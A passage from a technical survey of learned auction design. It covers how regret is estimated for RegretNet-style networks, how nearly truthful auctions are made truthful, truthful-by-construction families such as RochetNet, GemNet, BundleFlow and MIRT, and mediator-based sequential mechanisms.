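The misreport search can fail without any visible sign. Regret is a maximum, so a search that misses the best lie always underestimates it, making the auction look more truthful than it is. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) measured this on ALGnet, Rahme and colleagues' network, in auctions with three bidders and ten items. With 300 starting points, gradient ascent found an average regret of 0.00014 after 100 steps, 0.00156 after 300 and 0.00467 after 2,000. ALGnet's standard test used 300 steps.

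An exhaustive search is impossible because 1,000 possible bids on each of ten items give 10³⁰ misreports per bidder. You et al. instead let a bidder lie about one item at a time, which takes only 10,000 trials. The gain from the best such lie is a lower bound on regret. This bound averaged 0.00217, more than the 0.00156 from the standard test, so the standard test had missed profitable lies. They then started gradient ascent from these single-item lies and from their combination. For five bidders and ten items, this took 1.2 hours and matched the result of a 217-hour search from random starting points.

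Dütting and colleagues also tried sampling 100 random misreports per profile instead of using gradient ascent. Training was about four times faster on small auctions, with similar results, but regret was higher on large ones because 100 points are too few to cover a ten-dimensional space.

Network size matters less in small auctions. For two items, adding layers beyond two hidden layers of 100 units brought negligible gains. For three bidders and ten items, five layers gave the lowest regret among the networks with 100 units per layer. Dütting and colleagues proved that revenue and regret on new profiles approach their training values as the sample grows, and that larger networks need more samples. But the proof assumes regret is computed from the exact best misreport, so it doesn't cover errors from a search that misses that misreport.

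### Symmetry, attention and a second player

When bidders are identical and items are identical, RegretNet has to learn from data to treat them alike. EquivariantNet, by Rahme and others, builds in this symmetry. Each layer combines a bid with the totals for its bidder, its item and the whole table of bids, using the same weights for every bid. *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues, 2022) reports that EquivariantNet produced competitive results but did not beat RegretNet on revenue.

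Ivanov and colleagues kept the symmetry and added attention layers, in which the influence of one bid on another depends on the bids themselves. Their network, RegretFormer, can handle different numbers of bidders and items without retraining from scratch. They replaced the penalty schedule with a *regret budget*, the maximum regret the designer will accept, measured as a share of revenue. Training raises the penalty when regret exceeds the budget and lowers it otherwise. The budget starts loose and tightens gradually, because a strict limit at the start can trap the network in an auction with no regret and little revenue. They reported that RegretFormer earned more than RegretNet at the same budget.

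ALGnet, from Rahme and colleagues, removes both the schedule and the separate search for each profile. A second network, the misreporter, learns to predict each bidder's most profitable lie, and the two networks train against each other. The auction network minimises −(√P − √R) + R, where P is revenue and R is total regret. This objective has no settings to tune. Its main term comes from a method for making one-buyer auctions truthful, explained below. Rahme and colleagues present the gain as easier and faster training rather than much higher revenue.

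You and colleagues retested all three designs with their stronger search:

| Network | Auction | Revenue | Regret, original test | Regret, stronger test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 2 bidders, 2 items | 0.878 | 0.00026 | 0.00026 |
| ALGnet | 2 bidders, 2 items | 0.880 | 0.00071 | 0.00072 |
| RegretFormer | 2 bidders, 2 items | 0.902 | 0.00059 | 0.02165 |
| RegretNet | 3 bidders, 10 items | 5.54 | 0.00162 | 0.00162 |
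| ALGnet | 3 bidders, 10 items | 5.55 | 0.00156 | 0.00473 |
| RegretFormer | 3 bidders, 10 items | 6.18 | 0.00517 | 0.36580 |

RegretNet's test had been thorough enough, but RegretFormer's had used only one starting point, and its regret with ten items turned out to be about seventy times the originally reported figure. Its revenue of 0.902 is above 0.892, the most any truthful auction can earn. RegretFormer's revenue advantage over RegretNet therefore seems to come largely from bidder lies that its training and testing did not find.

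### Bundles

In a combinatorial auction, bidders report a value for every bundle of items, so ten items require 1,023 values per bidder. Dütting and colleagues handled only two bidders and two items in this setting. *Advancing Differentiable Economics* (Pham, Vaze and Chin, 2025) extended the approach with two networks, CANet, which resembles RegretNet, and CAFormer, which uses attention. Both calculate the probability that the seller allocates a bundle and multiply it by the probability that a particular bidder then receives it. This is meant to keep the total probability for each item and each bidder at or below 1.

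These limits do not guarantee that an allocation is possible. Suppose three bidders want the bundles AB, BC and CA. Giving each bidder their bundle with probability 1/2 uses each item with total probability 1. But any two of the bundles share an item, so only one bidder can win at a time, and the three probabilities can add up to at most 1, not 3/2. Pham and colleagues assumed in 2025 that some lottery over possible allocations always matches the learned one. Pham, Vaze and Chin acknowledge in *Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design* (2026) that such a lottery may not exist, and they approximate the learned allocation with a lottery over possible ones.

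The 2026 paper also introduces CAGraph, which represents bidders and items as a network. It earned up to 73.5 per cent more revenue than the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism in synthetic tests and up to 180 per cent more in a case study of airport slots, though that mechanism is a weak benchmark for revenue. Pham and colleagues measured regret before the conversion to a lottery and do not claim that it stays small afterwards.

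### Why a small average regret is not enough

Average regret can be small even when a bidder gains a lot by misreporting at rare value profiles. Suppose a seller charges one buyer 0.5 for an item, or 0.99 if the buyer reports a value above 0.99. With values uniform on [0, 1], truthful reports would bring in about 0.255, and average regret is only 0.0049. But regret is 0.49 when the buyer's value is above 0.99 and zero otherwise. A buyer with such a value will report 0.98 and pay 0.5, so the seller earns 0.25 rather than 0.255.

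A lie that gains the buyer almost nothing can greatly reduce the seller's revenue. Suppose a buyer values an item at 1 or 10 with equal chance. A buyer who reports 10 gets the item for 9.001, and one who reports 1 pays 1/9 for a one-in-nine chance of getting it. A buyer who values the item at 10 gains 0.999 by telling the truth and 1 by lying. The lie gains the buyer only 0.001, but it reduces the seller's average revenue from 4.56 to 0.11.

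With several bidders, one bidder's lie changes what is best for the others. In the first-price auction, for example, everyone bids below their value, and revenue falls from the 2/3 stated for truthful bids to 1/3. Conitzer, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Welfare-Preserving ε-BIC to BIC Transformation with Negligible Revenue Loss*, note that researchers usually state the revenue of nearly truthful auctions as if everyone reported truthfully, and leave revenue under strategic reports for future work.

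Ex post regret overstates a bidder's temptation to misreport in one respect, because it assumes that the bidder knows the other bids. Conitzer and colleagues prove that, on average, a bidder without this knowledge can gain no more by misreporting than one who has it. Some economists also argue that bidders will not bother to look for small gains, but bidders who take part in the same auction repeatedly may easily find them. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, add that truthfulness can break down when bidders' values follow a different distribution from the training data, since training controls regret only for the values it samples.

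### Making a nearly truthful auction truthful

With one buyer, a small discount is enough to make a nearly truthful auction truthful. Rahme and colleagues cite a result, credited to Noam Nisan, that any one-buyer auction with revenue P and average regret R can be converted into a truthful one that earns at least (√P − √R)².

The seller publishes every allocation and price that the auction could produce as a menu, cuts all the prices by a fraction η, and lets the buyer choose. Suppose the original auction would charge a truthful buyer p, but the buyer picks an option whose original price was p′. Let g be how much more the buyer values the chosen allocation. The buyer prefers it at the discounted prices, so g ≥ (1 − η)(p′ − p). At the original prices, switching could gain at most the buyer's regret r, so g ≤ r + p′ − p. Together these give p′ ≥ p − r/η, so the original price of the chosen option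 is at most r/η below p. If P is the original auction's expected revenue from truthful buyers and R is the expected regret, the menu's expected revenue is at least (1 − η)(P − R/η). This bound is largest at η = √(R/P), where it equals (√P − √R)².

In the example with values 1 and 10, a 1 per cent discount lowers the item's price to 8.911 and the lottery's to 0.11. The high type would now gain 1.089 from the item but only 1.001 from the lottery, so it buys the item, and the seller earns 4.51.

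Because of the square roots, even a small regret can noticeably lower the guaranteed revenue. For one additive buyer and two uniform items, You and colleagues measured a RegretNet revenue of 0.553 and a regret of 0.00023. The guaranteed revenue is 0.531, less than the 0.544 from selling the two items only as a pair. The actual loss may be smaller, but the seller cannot be sure of earning more than the pair would without a further calculation. The guarantee also requires the true regret, not an estimate from a weak search, and the buyer must find the best option on a menu that may be infinite.

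Rahme and colleagues use the same formula to compare auctions. An auction with revenue of 1.00 and regret of 0.01 guarantees revenue of 0.81, while one with revenue of 1.01 and regret of 0.02 guarantees about 0.75, so the first is better. ALGnet also applies the formula to several bidders, but whether the result holds for DSIC auctions in that setting is a major open problem. If each bidder separately picked a favourite option from a discounted menu, two bidders might pick the same item.

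An approximately BIC auction with several bidders can be converted to a BIC one by *replica-surrogate matching*. For each bidder, the seller draws two sets of random types from the bidder's prior and adds the bidder's reported type to the first set. The seller then matches the first set to the second to maximise total value less discounted payments, and charges Vickrey-Clarke-Groves prices for the match. The bidder enters the original auction as the type matched to their report. If no bidder can gain more than ε on average by lying in the original auction, and the discount is η, the seller loses at most a share η of revenue plus an amount proportional to nε/η for n bidders. The bidders' total welfare may also fall.

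Conitzer and colleagues avoid the welfare loss by working on a graph of each bidder's types, where each link's weight is how much one type would gain by posing as another. They repeatedly rotate outcomes among types and reduce payments until no type gains by lying. This keeps the overall distribution of allocations the same and lowers revenue by at most ε times the total number of types across all bidders. No method that preserves welfare can guarantee a smaller revenue loss.

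This conversion requires a finite set of types, drawn independently across bidders, and knowledge of each type's average allocation and payment. If ε is only an average regret, as in RegretNet, the same guarantee holds when all types are equally likely. Conitzer and colleagues prove that no such guarantee is possible in general when some types are more likely than others.

The bound on the revenue lost in conversion can also exceed the gain from learning. RegretNet's auction for two bidders and two items has revenue 0.878 and regret 0.00026. With a grid of ten values per item, the two bidders would have 200 types in all. If the grid left both figures unchanged, the conversion could lose up to 0.052, leaving a guaranteed revenue of 0.826. Two separate Myerson auctions earn 0.833 and are DSIC, while the converted auction is only BIC.

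## Auction families that are truthful by construction

RegretNet's auctions are only nearly truthful, and the known ways of repairing them can cost more revenue than training gained. The alternative is to search only among auctions in which no bidder can gain by lying, so that training only has to raise revenue.

### One buyer and a menu

A seller can make a mechanism truthful by fixing a menu before the buyer reports a type, then giving the buyer the option that a buyer of the reported type likes best. Lying never helps, because a false report can only bring an option from the same menu. If the menu includes getting nothing for a price of zero, the mechanism is also IR.

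Conversely, every truthful mechanism for one buyer is a menu, made up of every pair of allocation and payment that some report could produce. If a buyer preferred another pair to their own, they would make the report that produces it, and the mechanism would not be truthful. So each type already gets its favourite pair. *Mode Connectivity in Auction Design* (2023) derives this from a 1987 result by Jean-Charles Rochet and notes that the menu may have to be infinite.

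Each option gives the buyer a utility that is linear in their values. The optimal menu for values on [4,16] and [4,7], for example, charges 12 for both items or 8 for item 2 and half a chance of item 1, so the buyer's utility is

max(0, v₁ + v₂ − 12, v₁/2 + v₂ − 8).

A buyer with values 10 and 5 gets utility 3 from the pair and 2 from the lottery, so she chooses the pair. A buyer with values 7 and 6 gets 1 from the pair and 1.5 from the lottery, so she chooses the lottery.

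RochetNet, which Dütting and colleagues published alongside RegretNet, is a maximum of this kind whose weights are the probabilities and prices. During training, it replaces the buyer's choice with a softmax so that the derivative of revenue accounts for lost sales. Suppose the item costs 0.6 and a sampled buyer values it at 0.62. Without the softmax, the derivative reflects the extra revenue from a tiny price rise but not the sale lost if the price exceeds 0.62. With the softmax, this buyer might buy with probability about 0.6, and raising the price to 0.61 lowers the expected payment from 0.359 to 0.335. For a buyer with value 0.9, the same rise increases the expected payment from 0.599 to 0.608. In the finished auction the buyer takes the best option, so the approximation does not affect truthfulness.

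On the five one-buyer problems used to test RegretNet, RochetNet's revenue was within 0.002 of the optimum and never above it. MenuNet, which Weiran Shen, Pingzhong Tang and Song Zuo developed at about the same time, uses one network to produce the menu and another to model the buyer's choice. MenuNet can also handle buyers whose utility is not linear. Researchers have proved that some of the menus these two methods found are optimal.

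### Two menus and one item

When the other bidders' reports are held fixed, each bidder faces a one-buyer mechanism. A DSIC auction must therefore offer each bidder a menu that may depend on the others' reports but not on their own. *GEMNET* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) credits this result to Peter Hammond's 1979 work. In a second-price auction, each bidder's menu is to buy the item at the highest rival bid or to buy nothing.

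The difficulty is making the bidders' choices compatible. Suppose a seller has one item and offers it to each of two bidders for 0.1 less than the other's bid. If they bid their true values of 0.80 and 0.75, their prices are 0.65 and 0.70, and both want to buy it.

Tossing a coin between them would break truthfulness. Bidder 1 would win half the time and expect to gain 0.075. If bidder 1 reported 0.90 instead, bidder 2's price would rise to 0.80 and bidder 2 would refuse it. Bidder 1 would then get the item for certain at 0.65 and gain 0.15. A bidder's report doesn't affect that bidder's own menu, but whether there is a coin toss depends on the rival's choice, which bidder 1 can influence.

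### Affine maximisers

One way to avoid clashes is to choose a single outcome for everyone. An *affine maximiser* gives each bidder i a positive weight wᵢ and each outcome A a bonus λ(A), and selects the outcome A* that maximises

Σ wᵢvᵢ(A) + λ(A).

Bidder k pays

(1/wₖ) [max over A of (Σ wᵢvᵢ(A) + λ(A)) − Σ wᵢvᵢ(A*) − λ(A*)],

where both sums leave out bidder k. With equal weights and no bonuses, this is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism.

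The first term in the brackets does not depend on bidder k's report, so each outcome has a fixed price for bidder k, and these prices form a menu. Bidder k's utility from an outcome is the outcome's weighted total, including the bonus, less a constant, all divided by wₖ. The outcome that the seller selects is therefore the one bidder k prefers at these prices. This is true of every bidder, so they all prefer the same outcome.

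Bonuses can reproduce Myerson's auction when bidder A's value is uniform on [0,1] and bidder B's is uniform on [0,2]. Both bidders have weight 1, and the bonuses are 1/2 for selling to A and 1 for keeping the item. If A's value is 0.8 and B's is 1.2, selling to A scores 1.3, selling to B scores 1.2 and keeping the item scores 1. A wins and pays 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, as in Myerson's auction.

With two items, a bonus can favour bundling. Suppose bidder 1 values the items at 10.9 and 10.2, bidder 2 values them at 10.3 and 10.6, and giving both items to one bidder earns a bonus of 1/3. Giving the first item to bidder 1 and the second to bidder 2 scores 21.5, while giving both to bidder 1 scores 21.43 and giving both to bidder 2 scores 21.23. The seller therefore splits the items, and each bidder pays the rival's value for the item they win plus 1/3, for a total of 21.17. Without the bonus, the total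 would be 20.5. Apart from its reserve price, this is the auction that Okada and Mikami proved optimal for values uniform on [10,11].

Likhodedov and Sandholm (2004), in *Methods for Boosting Revenue in Combinatorial Auctions*, proposed searching for good weights and bonuses by computer. An affine maximiser for three bidders and ten items has over a million possible outcomes, each with its own bonus. Their *virtual valuations* auctions instead use a bonus for each pair of a bidder and a bundle, so the same setting has 3,072 bonuses. They improved the weights and bonuses by hill climbing, estimating revenue from sampled values. For two additive bidders and two items with uniformly distributed values, they estimated revenue of 0.87 for virtual valuations auctions and 0.88 for affine maximisers, compared with 0.67 for Vickrey-Clarke-Groves. The margin of error was 0.02, and later estimates were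 slightly lower.

In 2012, Pingzhong Tang and Sandholm studied a small subfamily with a bundling bonus and reserve prices. *Automated Design of Revenue-Maximizing Combinatorial Auctions* (2015) used economic insights to guide the search for virtual valuations auctions and reported the highest revenues then known for deterministic auctions.

These searches used only deterministic outcomes. *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (Curry, Sandholm and Dickerson, 2022) allowed lotteries and used a softmax to train the outcomes together with the bonuses. With one bidder, this method reduces to RochetNet. One trained auction had 2,048 available outcomes but used only ten on the sampled bids, which makes its rules easy to read.

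*A Scalable Neural Network for DSIC Affine Maximizer Auction Design* (Duan, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduces AMenuNet, which uses a transformer to produce the weights, bonuses and up to 1,024 outcomes of an auction. Its inputs are descriptions of the bidders and items, never the bids, so the auction stays DSIC. It can also run auctions with more bidders or items than it trained on. For three bidders and ten items with uniformly distributed values, its revenue was 5.59, compared with 5.35 for the method of Curry and colleagues and 5.31 for separate Myerson auctions.

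### What affine maximisers cannot express

Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that every DSIC mechanism is an affine maximiser if bidders may assign any value to any outcome. Auctions do not meet this condition, because bidders care only about what they receive and extra items never lower a bundle's value. Ron Lavi, Ahuva Mu'alem and Noam Nisan showed in 2003 that many truthful combinatorial auctions must still be "almost" affine maximisers. But the optimal auction for a particular prior is not always an affine maximiser.

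Even with one item, the optimal auction may not be an affine maximiser. Let bidder A's value a be uniform on [0,1] and bidder B's value b have density 2b on [0,1]. Their virtual values are 2a − 1 and 3b/2 − 1/(2b), so in Myerson's optimal auction A beats B when a exceeds 1/2 + 3b/4 − 1/(4b). This boundary is curved, but an affine maximiser's boundary between selling to A and selling to B is a straight line, because each bidder's value enters with a constant weight. For example, the line that meets the curve where both virtual values are zero and where both bidders have value 1 lets A win with a value of 0.77 against b = 0.8, but the optimal auction requires about 0.79.

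A learned affine maximiser can also earn less than the optimal revenue because of its training. On the one-buyer problem with values on [4,16] and [4,7], AMenuNet earned 9.62 instead of the optimal 9.78, although an affine maximiser for one buyer can express any menu.

### GemNet: repairing clashes by price

GemNet, by Wang and colleagues, keeps a separate menu for each bidder. One network produces the menu's options and another produces their prices, both using only the other bidders' reports. Each menu usually has 300 options, or 1,000 when there are more than five items. Training maximises revenue minus a penalty for allocating the same item more than once. For each sampled profile, the penalty applies to any item whose total probability of being won, summed over the bidders' chosen options, exceeds a limit slightly below 1.

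Some clashes remain, typically in up to 0.1 or 0.5 per cent of profiles, and an integer program removes them by changing prices. With two bidders, the method is:

1. Fix bidder 2's value at a point on a grid, which fixes bidder 1's menu.
2. For each grid value of bidder 1, find bidder 2's choice and mark the options on bidder 1's menu that clash with it.
3. Find the smallest total price change for which bidder 1 always prefers some option that fits to every option that clashes.

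The program needs integer variables to record which fitting option is best at each value. It always has a solution because the seller can make every option too expensive to choose.

In the example with the 0.1 discount, suppose bidder 2's value is 0.7. Bidder 2 buys whenever bidder 1 reports less than 0.8, so the program raises bidder 1's price from 0.6 to 0.8 to keep bidder 1 from wanting the item too. Doing this for every value of bidder 2 sets bidder 1's price at bidder 2's bid plus 0.1. Bidder 2 keeps the discount, and the two never both want the item. With more bidders, GemNet adjusts their menus one after another.

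The final auction is truthful because the networks' outputs and the price changes for a bidder depend only on the other bidders' reports, and each bidder always gets their favourite option. The auction must also never allocate an item twice, even at bids between grid points. Wang and colleagues therefore limit how fast the networks' outputs can change with the bids. If a winning probability changes by at most L per unit of bid and the grid step is ε, the total probability of an item promised to n bidders rises by at most nεL/2 within half a step, so the program holds back that much of every item. The program also requires each bidder's best option to beat their other options by enough that it stays best within half a step.

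This margin cannot hold at every grid point in a useful auction, because as a bidder's value rises, they switch at some point from buying nothing to buying, and the two options are tied there. The proof therefore does not fully rule out promising the same item twice near such switches, and a seller should check those regions separately. Truthfulness does not depend on the margin, but an auction that promises an item twice cannot be run as designed.

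With two bidders, two items and 100 × 100 grid points per bidder, solving the programs directly would take about three years in total, since there are 10,000 of them and they average 9,771 seconds each. GemNet skips the grid points that have no clashes, fixes most choices in advance, drops options that nobody would choose, and uses a coarser grid where the menus change slowly. This leaves 3,527 programs of about one second each.

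Wang and colleagues compared GemNet with earlier truthful methods on values uniform on [0,1]:

| Setting | Separate Myerson auctions | AMenuNet | GemNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 additive bidders, 2 items | 0.833 | 0.863 | 0.878 |
| 2 additive bidders, 5 items | 2.083 | 2.277 | 2.310 |
| 3 additive bidders, 3 items | 1.592 | 1.632 | 1.675 |
| 3 additive bidders, 5 items | 2.657 | 2.801 | 3.124 |
| 2 unit-demand bidders, 10 items | n/a | 1.291 | 1.429 |

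The gains over AMenuNet in the first three rows are 1 to 3 per cent. The paper's text gives 0.898 for the first row, but the table's figure is more credible because 0.898 is above the known limit for truthful auctions. The 12 per cent gain in the fourth row needs checking, because running that auction on two separate sets of five items would earn 6.25 from ten items, more than the 5.59 that AMenuNet earns from three bidders and ten items.

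GemNet also matched or nearly matched Yao's optimal revenue for two items, each with two possible values, and up to eight bidders. When each value was 3 with probability 0.3 and 7 otherwise, it earned the optimal 12.74 with two bidders, while AMenuNet earned 10.29. AMenuNet's shortfall comes from its training. An affine maximiser with a bonus of just under 7 for each unsold item would sell each item for about 7, which is optimal here. On one item with an irregular prior and three bidders, GemNet earned 2.346, slightly less than Myerson's optimum of 2.368.

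### Bundles

For additive buyers, a menu option needs only a price and a probability for each item. When a buyer's value depends on the combination of items, those probabilities don't fully describe the option. A half chance of a left shoe and a half chance of a right shoe could mean getting the pair half the time, or always getting a single shoe. A full description needs a probability for every bundle, and 50 items have about 10¹⁵ bundles.

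*BundleFlow* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2025) gives each menu option a price and a short list of weighted points, usually eight. A network trained beforehand moves each point to a nearby bundle, so each option is a lottery over at most that many bundles, which can be any the network reaches. Training the menu adjusts the points, weights and prices.

BundleFlow is exactly DSIC and IR for one buyer, provided that the weights used to find the buyer's favourite lottery are that lottery's true probabilities. The published formula also multiplies each weight by a correction for how the network stretches space. That correction applies to continuous densities, not isolated points, so the seller must ensure that the final weights sum to 1. Otherwise neither the guarantee nor the revenue figures hold.

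Wang and colleagues tested BundleFlow on simulated buyers from CATS, a standard generator of combinatorial bids, using menus of 5,000 options, or 20,000 for 150 items. In one setting with 50 items, BundleFlow earned 604, compared with 460 for a menu of fixed large bundles with learned prices and 319 for selling everything together. With ten items, where the fixed menu can list every bundle, it earned 182, slightly more than BundleFlow's 174.

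Limiting each option to one bundle cut the 50-item revenue to 279. Part of this drop must come from poor training, because a menu of single bundles can include all 50 items at the price that earns 319, although Wang and colleagues take the drop as evidence for the value of lotteries.

A version for several bidders would need GemNet's price adjustment, which relies on a grid of bidders' values. That grid is far too large when each bidder has a value for every bundle, and the multi-bidder case remains open.

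### Advertising feeds

Social media platforms sell places in a feed that mixes advertisements with ordinary posts, and the surrounding posts affect how often users click. A tent advertisement may get more clicks just below a hiking post than at the top of the feed. If a higher bid moves the advertisement to the top, the advertiser may do better by bidding less than a click is worth to them.

*MIRT* (Elahi, Soumalias and colleagues, 2026) uses a transformer to generate a set of candidate feeds without seeing the bids. The platform picks the candidate with the highest total value, counting both clicks at the advertisers' bids and users' engagement with posts, and charges Vickrey-Clarke-Groves prices within the set. This mechanism is an affine maximiser with equal weights, and the value of the ordinary posts acts as the bonus. The mechanism is DSIC whatever the transformer's weights are.

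The guarantee assumes that the platform knows the click rates. It also covers only truthfulness, since the chosen feed is the best of the candidates but not necessarily the best possible. With ten advertisements, 18 posts and 24 places, there are about 10²⁶ feeds with six advertisements, and MIRT compares 32 to 512 of them. Training rewards the transformer for the value of the best feed in each set, averaged over sampled bids, which encourages varied sets that suit different bids.

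In synthetic tests, MIRT with 256 candidates reached a total value of 32.5, compared with 31.1 for two earlier transformer methods that are only approximately truthful. Under those methods, advertisers could gain as much as 10 per cent of their utility by misreporting. Because Elahi and colleagues trained MIRT to maximise total value, its payments were not always higher. They were lower than those of the better earlier method when bids followed an exponential distribution (2.76 against 3.26) and higher when bids were uniform (7.14 against 6.35).

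### Comparing the families

A larger menu or network lets RochetNet, MenuNet and GemNet approximate any truthful auction in their settings, but a larger affine maximiser can still represent only auctions in its own family. GemNet's generality requires the integer programs, whose number grows with the number of bidders and items. None of these methods has to search for profitable lies during training, which took up much of RegretNet's time. In *Data Market Design through Deep Learning* (2023), a version of RochetNet for selling data trained in 11 to 12 minutes on one graphics processor.

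| Method | What it can express | What is guaranteed | Large tests | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RochetNet | Any one-buyer menu, given enough options | DSIC and IR | 2 items in the tests above | About 12 minutes in the data-selling version |
| AMenuNet | Affine maximisers with up to 1,024 outcomes | DSIC and IR | 3 bidders with 10 items; 7 bidders with 2 | Up to 8,000 rounds of 32,768 samples |
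| GemNet | Any truthful auction for additive or unit-demand bidders, given a large enough network | DSIC and IR, if no clashes remain near switches | 2 bidders with 10 items; 8 bidders with 2 | 15 minutes to a few hours, plus about an hour of integer programs for 2 bidders and 2 items |
| BundleFlow | One-buyer menus with at most 8 bundles per option | DSIC and IR, if the weights are true odds | 150 items | About 140 seconds for 50 items |
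| MIRT | The best of up to 512 candidate feeds | DSIC, if click rates are known | 10 advertisements and 18 posts in the main test | 40 passes through 40,000 sample users in most tests |

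## Sequential auctions: learning the designer's strategy in a zero-sum game

Every auction computed so far ends after one round of reports. A seller who deals with the same buyers repeatedly can make later rounds depend on earlier ones, and the buyers can spread their misreports over several rounds.

Linking the rounds can raise revenue considerably. Suppose a seller has one item today and another tomorrow for the same buyer. Each item is worth 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1 to the buyer with equal chance, and the buyer doesn't learn the second item's value until tomorrow. The best price for a single item is 1/2, which earns 0.3 on average, so two separate sales earn 0.6. The seller can instead also sell tomorrow's item today, for another 1/2. The buyer expects that item to be worth 1/2 and has no reason to refuse, so the seller earns 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. No mechanism earns more, because even a seller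 who could see tomorrow's value would get at most 0.5 on average for that item.

### A game with a mediator

Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games*, describe such problems as games on a tree. Each node represents a possible history at which a player, chance or the mediator moves, and the payoffs come at the ends of the branches. A player often cannot tell some nodes apart, such as those that differ only in a rival's value, and must act the same way at all of them.

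The mediator has its own payoff, such as revenue, and commits to a strategy in advance. Each other player's *direct* strategy is to report honestly and follow every recommendation. The designer must find the strategy that maximizes the mediator's payoff among those that make the direct strategy a best response for each player when the others play theirs.

In each round of a sequential auction, chance draws the bidders' values, the bidders report them, and the mediator allocates the item and collects payments. The bidders carry their remaining budgets into the next round. The mediator's strategy defines the rules of the auction, since it specifies an outcome for every history of reports.

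The *extensive-form correlated equilibrium*, which Bernhard von Stengel and Françoise Forges introduced in 2008, also fits this description. It extends Aumann's correlated equilibrium to games with several moves. The mediator recommends each move only when the player has to make it, and a player who disobeys gets no further advice.

### What the mediator may remember

*Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2022) shows that the difficulty of the design problem depends largely on the mediator's memory. If the players can report to a mediator who remembers everything, a linear program of polynomial size finds an optimal communication equilibrium.

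Each player only has to prefer honesty when the others are honest, so the program can leave out histories in which two or more players have lied. Each node of the enlarged game then consists of a true history and the story one player has told the mediator, which may be false. A tree with 1,000 histories and 100 possible stories leads to roughly 100,000 nodes. If players can withhold information but cannot lie, there are no false stories, and the program is only slightly larger than the original tree.

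In an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, the mediator may use only its exchanges with the player who is about to move, so in effect it forgets its exchanges with the others. Finding the best plan for such a mediator is NP-hard. Zhang and Sandholm conclude that this forgetting makes these problems hard. They argue that a real mediator, such as a ridesharing company, can remember what it hears, so communication equilibria often describe it better.

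Memory and lying also affect what the mediator can achieve. Zhang and colleagues computed the highest total payoff in two games. In one, a smuggler may bribe a sheriff to skip an inspection, and in the other, two drivers compete for passengers.

| Game | Full memory, players may lie | Full memory, players may only withhold | Extensive-form correlated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | 0.82 | 10.00 | 9.08 |
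| Ridesharing | 6.17 | 6.17 | 6.01 |

The possibility of lying eliminates nearly all the gains in the smuggling game. It does not reduce the gains in the ridesharing game, where the mediator does better with a full memory because it can pass information from one driver to the other.

A linear program of polynomial size may still be slow to solve. In a version of Battleship with 23,839 nodes, the linear program found the best extensive-form correlated equilibrium in 9 seconds but had not found the best communication equilibrium after an hour. Zhang and Sandholm also found that communication equilibria were often the hardest to compute, because the size of the enlarged game grows roughly with the square of the size of the tree.

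### Signals to a single follower

Signals are useless to a leader who faces one follower in a one-move game, but they can help when the game has several moves. *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* (Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) gives an example. The follower can leave at the start with a payoff of 2, or continue and then choose between two branches, in each of which the leader moves last. The leader wants an outcome worth 2 to the leader and 1 to the follower, but a follower who expected it would leave. Without signals, the leader's best commitment gives the leader 1 and the follower 3.

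With signals, the leader tosses a coin after the follower has continued and tells the follower which of the two outcomes to aim for. The leader commits to a strategy for each signal that makes the recommended branch the follower's best choice. The follower expects (1 + 3)/2 = 2 from continuing, so it is willing to continue, and the leader's average payoff rises to 1.5.

Signals also make the computation easier. Without them, finding the best commitment is NP-hard if the tree contains chance moves or if the two players sometimes move at the same time. Bošanský and colleagues proved that a leader who can send signals can find the optimum in polynomial time in both cases.

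### One agent over many periods

These results give running times in terms of the size of the tree, which grows exponentially with the number of periods. *Automated Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Zhang and Conitzer, 2021) studies the consequences for one principal and one agent. In each period, the agent privately observes the state of the world and reports it. The principal then takes an action that may affect the next state.

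One example is a company that manages a research group through annual reports. Each report states whether progress was satisfactory and whether the group wants an intern, an employee or nobody, which gives six possible reports. If the company has ten possible responses, there are 60 combinations of report and response each year, and about 778 million possible histories over five years.

Their linear program has a variable for the probability of each history and another for the payment that follows it. The constraints only need to ensure that the agent never gains by lying once and then telling the truth. Zhang and Conitzer proved that, if so, longer sequences of lies are not profitable either. But a lie can lead to a history that an honest agent would never produce, so the program must also specify what happens there.

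The program runs in polynomial time when the number of periods is fixed. If the number can grow, guaranteeing more than 7/8 of the principal's optimum is NP-hard. Mechanisms that ignore history and depend only on the date and the current report can earn an arbitrarily small share of the optimum. In the two-day sale, such a mechanism could not depend on whether the buyer had already paid for the second day's item.

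The problem is much easier if the agent is *myopic*, that is, cares only about the current period. The best mechanism then needs to remember only the previous report and action. The company could work backwards from the last year and solve at most 5 × 60 = 300 small one-period problems. But a myopic agent is not always better for the principal. A myopic buyer would refuse to pay today for tomorrow's item, so the seller would again get 0.6.

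Zhang and Conitzer tested both kinds of agent on random problems without payments. In the largest problems with directly opposed interests, a principal who assumed the agent would always be honest earned less than 20 per cent of the honest-agent benchmark, while the optimal mechanism earned about 70 per cent. The principal earned more from myopic agents when interests strongly conflicted, and more from patient agents when the conflict was mild or absent.

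### A deviator who looks for profitable lies

Zhang and colleagues replaced the linear program with a contest between two players. Let μ be the mediator's strategy, u₀(μ) the mediator's payoff when everyone is direct, and gᵢ(μ, xᵢ) the amount that player i gains by playing xᵢ instead. The design problem is:

maximise u₀(μ) subject to gᵢ(μ, xᵢ) ≤ 0 for every player i and every strategy xᵢ.

Putting a price λ on the gains turns the constraints into a penalty. The mediator chooses μ to maximise, and a *deviator* chooses the strategies xᵢ to minimise,

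u₀(μ) − λ Σ gᵢ(μ, xᵢ).

This is a zero-sum game. The deviator can always play honestly, which makes every gᵢ zero, so the penalty never benefits the mediator. Zhang and colleagues proved that λ has a finite critical value above which the mediator's best strategies are exactly the optimal mechanisms. This value comes from the dual variables of the incentive constraints.

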